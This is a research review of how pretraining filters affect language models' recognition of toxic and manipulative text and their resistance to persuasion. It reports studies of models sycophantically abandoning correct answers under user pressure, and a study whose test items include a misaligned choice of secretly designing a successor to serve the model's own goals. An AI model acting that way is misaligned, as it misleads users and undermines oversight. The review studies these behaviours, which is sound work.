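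They did this because Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, with up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine. Russian web pages about them are therefore likely to give only the state's view. But deleting a topic also deletes whatever dissent exists, such as an exile's article against the war or advice for gay readers in Russian. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may lose social and cultural nuance, including forum discussions. They don't report how much of the deleted text was propaganda or how much propaganda remained, so the filter's accuracy is unknown. They also haven't tested the finished model for political bias, and warn that it may still repeat Russian propaganda.

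Blocking sites is more precise, but it works only on known addresses. NewsGuard, quoted in Techdirt, warns that the Pravda network keeps adding new ones and that the articles it republishes also appear elsewhere. In the Chinese results, a list of known government and news sites would likewise have caught only about an eighth of the matching documents in CulturaX. Searching for copied wording, as Waight and colleagues did, would catch more, but a developer would first need a large collection of the scripts. The search would also remove documents by critics who quote the scripts at length.

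A classifier for rhetoric would have to be trained on labelled examples, which are scarce. One public set of news articles annotated for propaganda, which Li, Haider and colleagues include in a survey of similar resources, has 536 articles, mostly from the United States and other Western countries. Even a good classifier might let the first library passage through, because it has no insults, slogans or appeals to fear. The classifier could detect the deception only if it had the information that the library had been shut for five months.

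## How filtering affects a model's ability to recognise toxic and manipulative text

Propaganda in a training collection doesn't necessarily harm a model's ability to identify manipulative text when asked. A model might even need to be trained on some harmful text to recognise more of it, in which case filtering out such text would weaken that ability. The most direct way to find out is to train the same model on differently filtered collections and test each version. Researchers have done this with toxic text, and their results are the closest evidence available on manipulation.

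### Training with and without toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and The Pile. For the main toxicity experiment, they took C4 without its word-list filter, scored the documents for toxicity with Perspective, and dropped those above one of five thresholds. They also tried dropping the documents with the lowest scores, and tested the word-list filter separately.

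They then measured two abilities. For identification, they gave each model further training on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and tested it on examples it had not seen. For generation, they gave each model openings likely to elicit abuse and used Perspective to score its continuations. The table shows the average change in each ability compared with a model trained on unfiltered C4.

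| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Identifying toxic text | Generating toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score below 0.06 | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any word on the C4 list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

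Stricter filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at identifying it. Removing the least toxic text had the opposite effects and gave the best identification score on all four tests.

Most of the loss at the strictest threshold came from DynaHate, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements that people wrote to fool classifiers. On its final round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Models that had read little toxic text could apparently still learn typical cases from labelled examples, but had more trouble with cases written to be difficult.

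Having less text of any kind is unlikely to be the only reason the models did worse, even though the strictest filter removed 39% of the data. When Longpre and colleagues removed code and mathematics from The Pile in the same study, they lost 19% of the data, but identification rose by 0.2%. Removing books took out only 7% of the data but lowered identification by 1.3%. Books contained more profane, toxic and sexual text than any other source in The Pile.

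The toxicity filters also lowered question-answering scores, by 2.7% at the strictest threshold. For general ability, the amount of text removed may matter more than whether it is toxic. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), an experiment with very small models, removing toxic sentences slightly lowered general performance, but so did removing the same number of harmless ones.

The smaller changes in the table could be noise, because Longpre and colleagues could not afford to repeat their experiments. Their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, although the averages nearly match. The 5.2% loss is harder to dismiss as noise, and filtering The Pile at the same threshold also lowered identification, by 2.7%.

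Developers rarely filter this strictly. The toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed less than 1% of each group's mentions, and the Apertus filter removes about 5% of documents. The rows in the table closest to these removal rates show losses of less than 1%. If the results apply to current models, an ordinary toxicity classifier probably harms recognition little, while a word list as broad as C4's might harm it somewhat more.

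### A quality filter with the opposite effect

Longpre and colleagues also tested the quality classifier behind PaLM, an earlier Google model, which favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The strictest version kept less than half of C4, yet the resulting model was 1.8% better at identifying toxic text and 9.6% more likely to generate it. (One table caption states that identification got worse, but the numbers beneath it and the main text agree that it improved.)

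Books are again a likely explanation. They score highly for quality but contain strong language and erotic scenes. Across both collections, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. A filter that favours text resembling books may therefore keep proportionally more insults and threats, along with the surrounding story that shows what they mean.

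The result may not hold for newer quality filters. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), filtering for educational content is associated with lower toxicity. FineWeb-Edu's classifier may therefore reduce a model's exposure to abusive text even without a toxicity filter, but nobody seems to have measured how this affects the model's ability to recognise such text.

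The study's design raises two further doubts. Perspective both filtered the training data and judged the models' output, so the drop in toxic generation partly reflects what Perspective scores as toxic, including its raters' biases. Every model also had extra training on labelled examples before the identification tests, so the scores measure classifiers built from the models rather than assistants answering a question. Longpre and colleagues suspect that performance in the two settings is strongly correlated but didn't test this.

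### Adding posts from 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment, but added toxic text to a clean collection instead of removing it from one. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and mixed in posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, varying their share of the mixture from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Olmo twice on each mixture, using 20 to 26 billion tokens.

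Their hypothesis concerns how a network stores concepts. It represents each concept as a direction in a space of numbers, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and define it for a concept i as

entanglement of i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

Here v_i and v_j are the directions of concepts i and j, each with a length of 1. A value of 0 means concept i is at right angles to every other concept, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. If toxicity is entangled with slang, for example, pushing a model away from toxicity will also push it away from slang. In toy networks with four dimensions and twelve concepts, the rarest concepts started more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the researchers added examples of them.

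To look for the same effect in the Olmo models, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a network's internal numbers. The models have 384 attention heads, small components that each track different relationships in a text. The researchers trained one probe per head to tell whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. With 25% 4chan in a model's training data, the average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate than with none, but the number of heads with very accurate probes also grew. The models' ability to detect toxic statements rose steadily with the share of 4chan.

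They then tested whether a clearer concept of toxicity makes a model easier to control. Their main method, steering, shifts the numbers in the 30 chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores (0 to 100) for the models' output on two sets of prompts, and the models' error in predicting ordinary web text.

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
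|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the C4-only model. When both were weakly steered, it was less toxic, and its prediction error barely increased. Stronger steering increases prediction error, so a fair comparison should use settings that increase it by similar amounts, as medium steering did for the 4chan model and strong steering did for the C4-only model. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen prompts but slightly more toxic on the others. The advantage may be clearest on ToxiGen because the probes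 were trained on it.

The benefit faded when 4chan made up more than 10% of the text, although the steered models remained less toxic than the steered C4-only model. Models trained with 4chan data were also less toxic after two common kinds of post-training. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity on ToxiGen prompts was 38.9 for the C4-only model, 27.5 with 10% 4chan and 26.9 with 15%. The effect nearly vanished after training on example answers alone, where the corresponding figures were 39.3, 37.6 and 37.5.

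Li, Chen and colleagues describe their results as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data, but that claim is too strong for an experiment on a single small model family trained on about 20 billion tokens. They also didn't train a control group on extra text from a friendlier forum. Posts from 4chan contain slang, politics and quarrels as well as abuse, and all of these are scarcer in C4. The models may have improved partly because they saw more informal argument, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of exposure to toxicity.

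### Removing knowledge and removing tendencies

Other experiments suggest that filtering pretraining data does what its designers want. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They listed technical terms from papers on the subject and removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models knew little of the target material and did as well as a model trained on unfiltered data at everything else the researchers tested. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training.

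O'Brien and colleagues noticed that this seemed inconsistent with the work on toxicity. In both the 4chan experiment and *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a study that filtered and rewrote harmful text, models trained on filtered data could be easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters were meant to remove different things. Precise knowledge, such as how a particular virus mutates, comes from a small number of documents, and a model that isn't trained on them can't infer it. A tendency, such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise facts and can arise from almost any text. They expect filtering to be a lasting safeguard only when the target is precise knowledge, and present this as speculation.

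The distinction needs qualifying, because filtering clearly changes a base model's tendencies. The strictest filter in Longpre and colleagues' study halved toxic generation. O'Brien and colleagues' point is about whether the change lasts when someone attacks or retrains the model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. It added text about well-behaved AI to a model's training data and found that also filtering out existing discussion of AI improved the model's behaviour only marginally.

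Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, examined how well filtering removes knowledge from models of different sizes. They filtered medical text out of FineWeb-Edu and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One method dropped whole documents, as nearly all pretraining filters do, while another hid only the medical words and phrases.

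The damage from filtering can be expressed as a slowdown in training. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power, the slowdown is 30-fold. For the largest models, dropping documents caused a slowdown of roughly that size, while hiding the medical tokens caused one of more than 7,000-fold. The models trained with hidden tokens also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Both methods became more effective as models grew, which is a reason not to assume that larger models will make up for whatever a filter removes.

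Some of the loss may be easy to reverse. In *DETER* (2026), a later study that also filtered medical text, the largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. That is far fewer than the 300 million tokens in the weapons study, but predicting an article's wording is easier than answering expert questions.

### Recognising a subject without knowing it

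Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can recognise a subject that a filter has removed. Probes trained to tell medical words from others did almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones. After the same refusal training, models trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, while refusing few other questions. Models trained without medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

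This seems to conflict with the finding that filtering out toxic text makes toxicity harder to identify. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to the words each task involves. A model that has never seen "catheter" can recognise a medical question because the words are unfamiliar. Toxic text lacks this clue because people build insults from ordinary words, all of which the model has seen, though not in a toxic context.

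A further test supported the explanation. Probes on the filtered models did poorly at distinguishing articles on neurology from articles on infectious disease, because the words in both were equally unfamiliar to the models. After filtering, the models could still detect that a text was unlike their training data, but they were poor at telling different kinds of unfamiliar text apart.

As with toxicity, a model that had read very little manipulative text could not recognise it by how unfamiliar it looked. The press officer's passage about the library contains no unusual words, and "experts agree" can introduce either a fair summary or a false one.

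Recognising toxic or manipulative text is not a tendency and depends only partly on precise facts, so it doesn't fit neatly under either heading in *Deep Ignorance*. To see through the library passage, a model needs to know that people invoke unnamed experts to avoid scrutiny, judge whether this writer is doing so, and know that the library was shut for five months of 2020. Filters could affect each of these differently. Textbooks and encyclopedias, which educational filters favour, explain the techniques. Skill at judging particular cases probably comes from reading many real arguments, honest and dishonest, and the replies to them. A filter may drop the only page that contains a local fact, but the user can supply it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use dangerous knowledge once it was in the prompt, so a missing fact is easier to repair than poor judgement.

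### How well models detect propaganda and manipulation

Any effect of filtering would hardly matter if current models were very good at spotting manipulation. The evidence of their ability is mixed, and much of it comes from models that newer ones have replaced.

Propaganda research has moved from labelling whole articles to finding particular techniques. Earlier datasets labelled every article by its outlet's reputation, so a classifier could succeed by learning the style of a few websites. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) describes a 2020 competition in which systems had to find the exact words that used a technique and then name the technique. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) gives the best system's F1 score as 0.62, where 1 is perfect. That system is now six years old, but examples of many techniques are still scarce. *ProBel* (2026) uses 23 techniques and also combines them into six broader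 groups because many are so rare in its data. The most common technique in such datasets is loaded language, which is also the most visible in a text's wording.

A single score can misrepresent how well a model detects manipulation in conversations. *MentalManip* (2024) is a collection of dialogues, some of which contain manipulation, such as playing on a person's weakness. A model has to identify which ones do. In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly identified 95% of the manipulative dialogues and was right 74% of the time overall. The reported figures imply that about 68% of the dialogues were manipulative, so always answering "yes" would have been right about 68% of the time. They also imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged more than 70% of the harmless dialogues. When the researchers included worked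 examples with reasoning in the prompt, the implied false-alarm rate fell to about 43%, apparently on a somewhat different set of dialogues. All of these tests used only dialogues on which three human reviewers had agreed, which excluded ambiguous cases.

Performance also depends on the kind of manipulation. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) tested models including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 70B on seven kinds of harm. The models scored from 65.2% to 89.7% and were consistently weak at detecting text that undermines a person's autonomy.

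Detecting fallacies, or common errors of reasoning, has a similar problem with false alarms, because many fallacies share their form with good arguments. For example, it is reasonable to cite a professor of medicine on vaccines, but not a film star. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) tested a classifier on valid arguments that matched the form of a fallacy. The classifier raised false alarms on 56.6% of 53 such arguments, all confirmed as valid by three people, compared with 16.6% of the harmless examples that came with one dataset. It had mostly learned to recognise kinds of argument rather than judge whether they were sound.

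The three human annotators in that study did better, catching seven, seven and six of the eight real fallacies hidden among the arguments. Eight items are too few for a reliable human baseline, and people's judgement can also depend on who they think wrote the text. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people and language models to rate the logic of online comments. People rated fallacious comments 1.47 points lower than sound ones when they had no information about the author, but only 0.42 points lower when a label credited the comment to a human. The models' ratings changed much less with the label. Gemini 2.5 Flash penalised fallacies the most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more lenient.

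### Agreement on what counts as manipulation

Low scores don't always mean that a model is wrong, since people also disagree about what counts as manipulation. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 people checked an automated scorer that looked for influence techniques in conversations between AI agents. They rejected about a third of the passages it had labelled as manipulation, compared with about a fifth for most other techniques. For example, the scorer had counted the reframing of a finding as manipulation, which many people would consider an ordinary part of discussion. But when two people checked the same conversation, they gave the same answer to only 73% of the questions. When their answers matched, they agreed with the scorer 91% of the time.

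Newer models also disagree with each other. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the persuasive strategies in 75 product descriptions. They generally agreed with each other less than human annotators did, especially on categories that called for subjective judgement.

Judges agree much more when they can see the facts. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) covers conversations in which speakers mislead others, including by leaving things out. Two graduate students who had all the relevant evidence reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78, and their agreement with the dataset's AI-generated labels was 0.82. Experts rating the quality of arguments reached only 0.26 to 0.51. The students' figures come from 100 examples and measure how repeatable the labels are, not how well anyone would do without the evidence.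 Still, they suggest that much of the difficulty comes from not knowing what a speaker has concealed. No pretraining filter would fully solve that, because many manipulative messages concern private or recent events.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) points out that most of these benchmarks have no connection to how people actually respond. They record whether annotators would call a text manipulative, which may differ from whether it deceives anyone.

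### From toxicity to manipulation

No published study seems to have trained models on differently filtered datasets and then tested how well they detect manipulation, propaganda or fallacies. The claim that filtering weakens this ability is therefore an inference from the results on toxicity.

Researchers could test this by training one model on a collection without manipulative text, another on a collection missing the same amount of honest text in a similar style, and a third on everything. They would then need to test the models on matched pairs, such as the valid and fallacious arguments above, because a model that called everything manipulative would do well on many existing benchmarks. The experiment would be simple in design, but it would be expensive, and identifying the manipulative text would be hard.

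Rathi and Radford's explanation for the toxicity results is the strongest reason to accept the inference, because it applies to anything people express in ordinary words. Longpre and colleagues' results also indicate that further training on labelled examples may not fully repair the loss, at least for difficult cases. Filters can also remove the text from which models learn recognition most directly, such as replies that quote a manipulative claim to expose it.

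There are also good reasons to doubt that the toxicity results extend to manipulative text. The experiments varied how much toxic text a model read, but common filters let plenty of calm propaganda through. A model trained on filtered web text has probably read a great deal of manipulative writing, though usually without a reply that points out the deception. Toxicity filters mainly remove crude and insulting manipulation, which is also the easiest to recognise.

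Filtering may also have less effect at larger scale. The toxicity studies used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a collection of several trillion tokens contains many examples of even a rare kind of text. In the medical studies, however, filtering became more effective as models grew, though those filters aimed to remove a subject almost completely. Some of the ability that seems to be missing is also easy to recover. In *Follow My Lead* (2025), language models classified fallacies substantially better when given step-by-step rules, so they evidently had some of the necessary understanding already.

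GPT-4o, the fallacy classifier and the scorer of agents' conversations all raised too many false alarms. If filters had deprived them of manipulative examples, as is usually feared, one would expect them to miss manipulation instead. A shortage of honest persuasion in the training data could cause false alarms, because a model trained on few sound appeals to emotion or authority might classify any such appeal as manipulative. Quality filters that penalise personal and quarrelsome writing could contribute to that shortage. But the prompts and labelled examples in these tests are a simpler explanation, and nobody has compared false alarms between models trained with and without those filters.

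## How filtering affects a model's resistance to persuasion

A model can recognise a manipulative tactic when asked about it and still give way to the same tactic in conversation. An assistant shown the press officer's passage about the town library might point out that "experts agree" names no experts. But if it tells a user that the library is well used, and the user replies that experts agree nobody goes there any more, it may apologise and change its answer. Recognising the tactic only requires it to classify a text, while resisting it requires weighing the user's claim against its own answer, and its training to be helpful may push it towards agreement. A filter could therefore affect resistance without affecting recognition, or the other way round.

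### Measuring resistance and openness to correction

Most tests of resistance use questions with known answers. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested nine models like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. If it was right, it receives three messages in a row arguing for a wrong option. If it was wrong, it receives three messages arguing for the correct one.
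3. After each message, the researchers ask the original question again. They leave this check out of the conversation history, so the model doesn't see that they are testing it.

This gives two scores: the share of correct answers that the model abandons, and the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

To see why both are necessary, suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

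| Model | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| Always gives in | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Usually judges well | 12 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 80 |

The stubborn model has a perfect resistance score, but it ends with 20 fewer right answers than the third model because it ignores every valid correction. A test that reported only the first column would rank it best.

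Counting all changed answers together is no better, since the third model changed 44 answers and improved by doing so. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of eleven frontier models, warns that a single rate of this kind mixes self-corrections with capitulations. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. The study also found that how models rank when the user states an opposing opinion is almost unrelated to how they rank when the user merely challenges the answer, so a model that resists one kind of pressure may not resist the other.

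### How easily models give way

The next table shows some of Tan and colleagues' results after three messages. The knowledge questions come from a hard exam in professional subjects. In the safety questions, the model has to pick the one safe option.

| Model | Knowledge: correct answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: correct answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
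|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 96% | 24% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |

The paper states that GPT-4o kept its correct position in only 27% of cases, but that figure is the share of all knowledge questions it still had right, including those it initially got wrong. It kept about 49% of its initially correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B adopted almost any answer to a knowledge question that someone argued for. GPT-4o was more discerning on those questions, but it rejected about three-quarters of valid corrections on safety questions.

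Tan and colleagues also compared six persuasive techniques with simply repeating the other answer. Across both kinds of question, the seven open models abandoned 76% of their correct answers when the user repeated a wrong one, and about 66% when the user added an emotional appeal. The two OpenAI models gave way more often to arguments that cited evidence (41%) than to repetition (32%). For the open models at least, the main weakness seems to be deference to any confident assertion. Recognising manipulative tactics would not help much, because repetition involves hardly any tactic to recognise.

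*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) similarly found that casual, confident rebuttals worked best, with a persuasion rate of 84.5%. But in every set-up, models abandoned correct answers less often than incorrect ones, so they were not agreeing with everything.

Newer models can still be persuaded to abandon correct answers, though at widely varying rates. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), false claims from users led models to change a correct judgement to an incorrect one 13% to 27.5% of the time. The rate for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was 18%. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

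Repeated pressure makes some models give in more often and others less often. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that three models gave in more often when the user stated a wrong opinion over several rounds instead of once. But *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which examined the written reasoning of five models that handle both images and text, found that Grok 4.2 Reasoning went along with the user 37% of the time after a single message and 11% over several turns. For Mistral Small 4, the rates were 61% and 57%. Appeals to authority worked better than social pressure in a single message but worse over several turns.

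Most of these conversations are short. *SPINE* (2026) extends them to up to 25 turns and bases each new challenge on the model's last reply. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes a test in which a supposed physician repeats an objection to a diagnosis for ten turns. The test scores changes in both directions.

### Where the weakness arises

Pretraining filters can affect a model's resistance to persuasion only if that resistance depends partly on pretraining. The usual explanation is that models give in because of a later stage, preference training, in which they learn to produce the answers that people or other models prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. Three studies from autumn 2026 tested this explanation by following open models through training.

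*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families with three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer on mathematics or medicine after a rebuttal. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third covers flattery, such as validating users who ask for advice or accepting a doubtful premise. The table shows the averages for the three families.

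| Behaviour | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or indulges the user | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training changed little. Flattery usually increased most when the models learned from example answers, but base models already flattered a good deal and gave up many correct answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of flattery. It may still have an indirect effect, because many of the example answers were written by frontier models that had been through preference training.

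Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They define

gap = log P(the model's answer) − log P(the suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. A claim with a push of 1.5 will switch a model with a gap of 1 but not one with a gap of 2, even though it influences both equally. Post-training made the models' leads over their second choices about two to twenty times larger. A released model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model even if the user's claim influences both equally.

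Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families. Every base model already gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. In 196 of 200 comparisons between sources or wordings, the released model ranked them in the same order as its base model. This kind of deference evidently comes from pretraining.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, but released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. A wrong suggestion swayed the post-trained models on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when the same sentence came as a reply to their answer.

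*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also found that base models usually resisted users' unethical views for longer than their post-trained versions. Qwen2.5 72B resisted for an average of 1.77 of five turns before post-training and 1.32 after.

The largest of the three autumn studies disagrees. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured 741 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from 30 model lineages. They wrote the model's first answer themselves, so that every checkpoint had the same position to defend. In one test, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The conversation shows the assistant calling this wrong, and the user then replies that it was acceptable. Huang and Cai also ran each test with the opposite first answer. They calculated

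capitulation = chance of switching after an opposing opinion − chance of switching after a neutral remark

The subtraction matters because models often switch answers when given no reason to. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B dropped 46% of the answers after a neutral remark.

In most lineages, capitulation appeared before post-training, which typically raised or lowered it by about 0.11. Olmo 3's capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps after its developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining, but Apertus's stayed low until the model was trained on example answers.

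The studies probably disagree about base models because they tested them differently. Yao and colleagues challenged the models' own factual answers, and could measure the response in only three base models. Huang and Cai often assigned models a moral judgement that they would not have made, which probably made them more likely to abandon it. Yang and colleagues went beyond a bare challenge, using rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations. All three studies found that some deference predates preference training, but they differ on how much of it comes from pretraining.

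Post-training can also produce very different assistants from the same pretraining data. Huang and Cai compared Hermes 3 with Meta's assistant, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. On the peanut question, the opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of switching from 0.12 to 0.94, but Meta's only from 0.49 to 0.60.

Quality filtering might have contributed to the jump in Olmo 3. The DCLM classifier favours web pages that resemble an assistant's answers, so it might bring some of an assistant's deference into pretraining. Apertus is a reason to doubt this, because its pretraining data also included instruction-style sources and its capitulation stayed low. Huang and Cai can't isolate the cause in either family, since data, training methods and model size varied together.

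### Training models to resist and accept persuasion

If resistance depends mostly on post-training, developers may be able to teach it directly. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether it gave the right answer and how many right answers followed it:

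score of a reply = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all the replies directly below it

A reply that says only "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads the debate back to the truth. The researchers used pairs of better and worse replies for preference training. One version included only examples of resisting bad arguments, another included only examples of accepting good ones, and a third balanced the two. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B performed on new debates after training.

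| Training | Keeps a correct answer | Accepts a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resistance training alone nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help this model keep correct answers, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. Balanced training improved both abilities. In a separate test, asking "Are you sure?" cut the original model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the model with balanced training stayed at about 73%.

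Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what determined whether a smaller model with the same training switched answers. They could predict about 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it gave to its current answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The training had apparently taught the model to rely on its existing knowledge.

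A model can compare two answers only if it has learned something about the subject, so pretraining affects its resistance to persuasion even if post-training matters more. Filters that keep textbooks and encyclopedias should help the model defend established facts, but it will have little relevant knowledge to draw on when someone misleads it about last Saturday's visitors to a small-town library.

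Tan and colleagues tried a similar approach on Llama 3.1 8B. On safety questions, balanced training cut the share of correct answers the model abandoned from 94% to 14%, and the model still accepted 70% of valid corrections. Training only for resistance cut abandonment to 0.7%, but the model then accepted just 1.2% of corrections. Balanced training helped much less on knowledge questions, where the model still abandoned 74% of its correct answers, down from 97%. Instructing the model to be cautious and consider all the evidence left that figure at 95%.

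The benefit may also depend on the model. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 93% to 100% on robustness after fine-tuning on examples of persuasion, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% to 46%.

### Pretraining text about AI and later behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* provides the clearest evidence that pretraining text can shape a model's later dispositions, though it tested models' choices and not their resistance to argument. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed discussion of AI using a keyword list that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For others, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the training text, about AI systems making high-stakes decisions either well or badly.

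Each test question offered an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as secretly designing a successor to serve the model's own goals. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training come from tests in which the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
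| Filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Filtered, with good examples added throughout | 4% | 7% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 43% |

Filtering alone lowered the base model's rate by 14 percentage points, but the benefit shrank to 6 points after post-training. With three other prompts, the benefit was between 4 and 10 points. When the researchers also added good examples, filtering lowered the base model's rate by only 5 points. After post-training, the difference was at most about 3 points, and with one prompt the filtered model did slightly worse.

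The good examples also reduced base models' misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

The filter in this experiment removed text about a particular subject, whereas ordinary quality and toxicity filters select by style or offensiveness. Each model made its choice in a single turn, with nobody arguing against it. The result makes it plausible that text showing people standing by good reasons, or changing their minds when they should, could influence how a model handles disagreement, but it doesn't show that removing such text makes a model easier to persuade.

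### Two hypotheses about exposure

One hypothesis is that training on manipulative text makes a model more resistant to manipulation. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes research on "prebunking", in which people see weakened examples of manipulation before they encounter full-strength ones. One field experiment showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. In another study, people who produced misinformation themselves in a game called *Bad News* became more resistant to it than people who were only exposed to it.

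Prebunking is only loosely comparable to pretraining. A prebunking video shows a weakened example of manipulation and labels it as such, while propaganda in pretraining data usually appears at full strength and without a warning. The dialogues that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used are closer to prebunking, because they pair a misleading argument with a better response. Their success supports teaching a model how to respond to such arguments, but it isn't evidence that exposure alone helps.

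The best evidence that exposure alone could help a model resist persuasion comes from experiments on other behaviour. Adding 4chan posts to pretraining data made toxicity easier to suppress later. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model shown bad examples throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions 21% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The paper suggests that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

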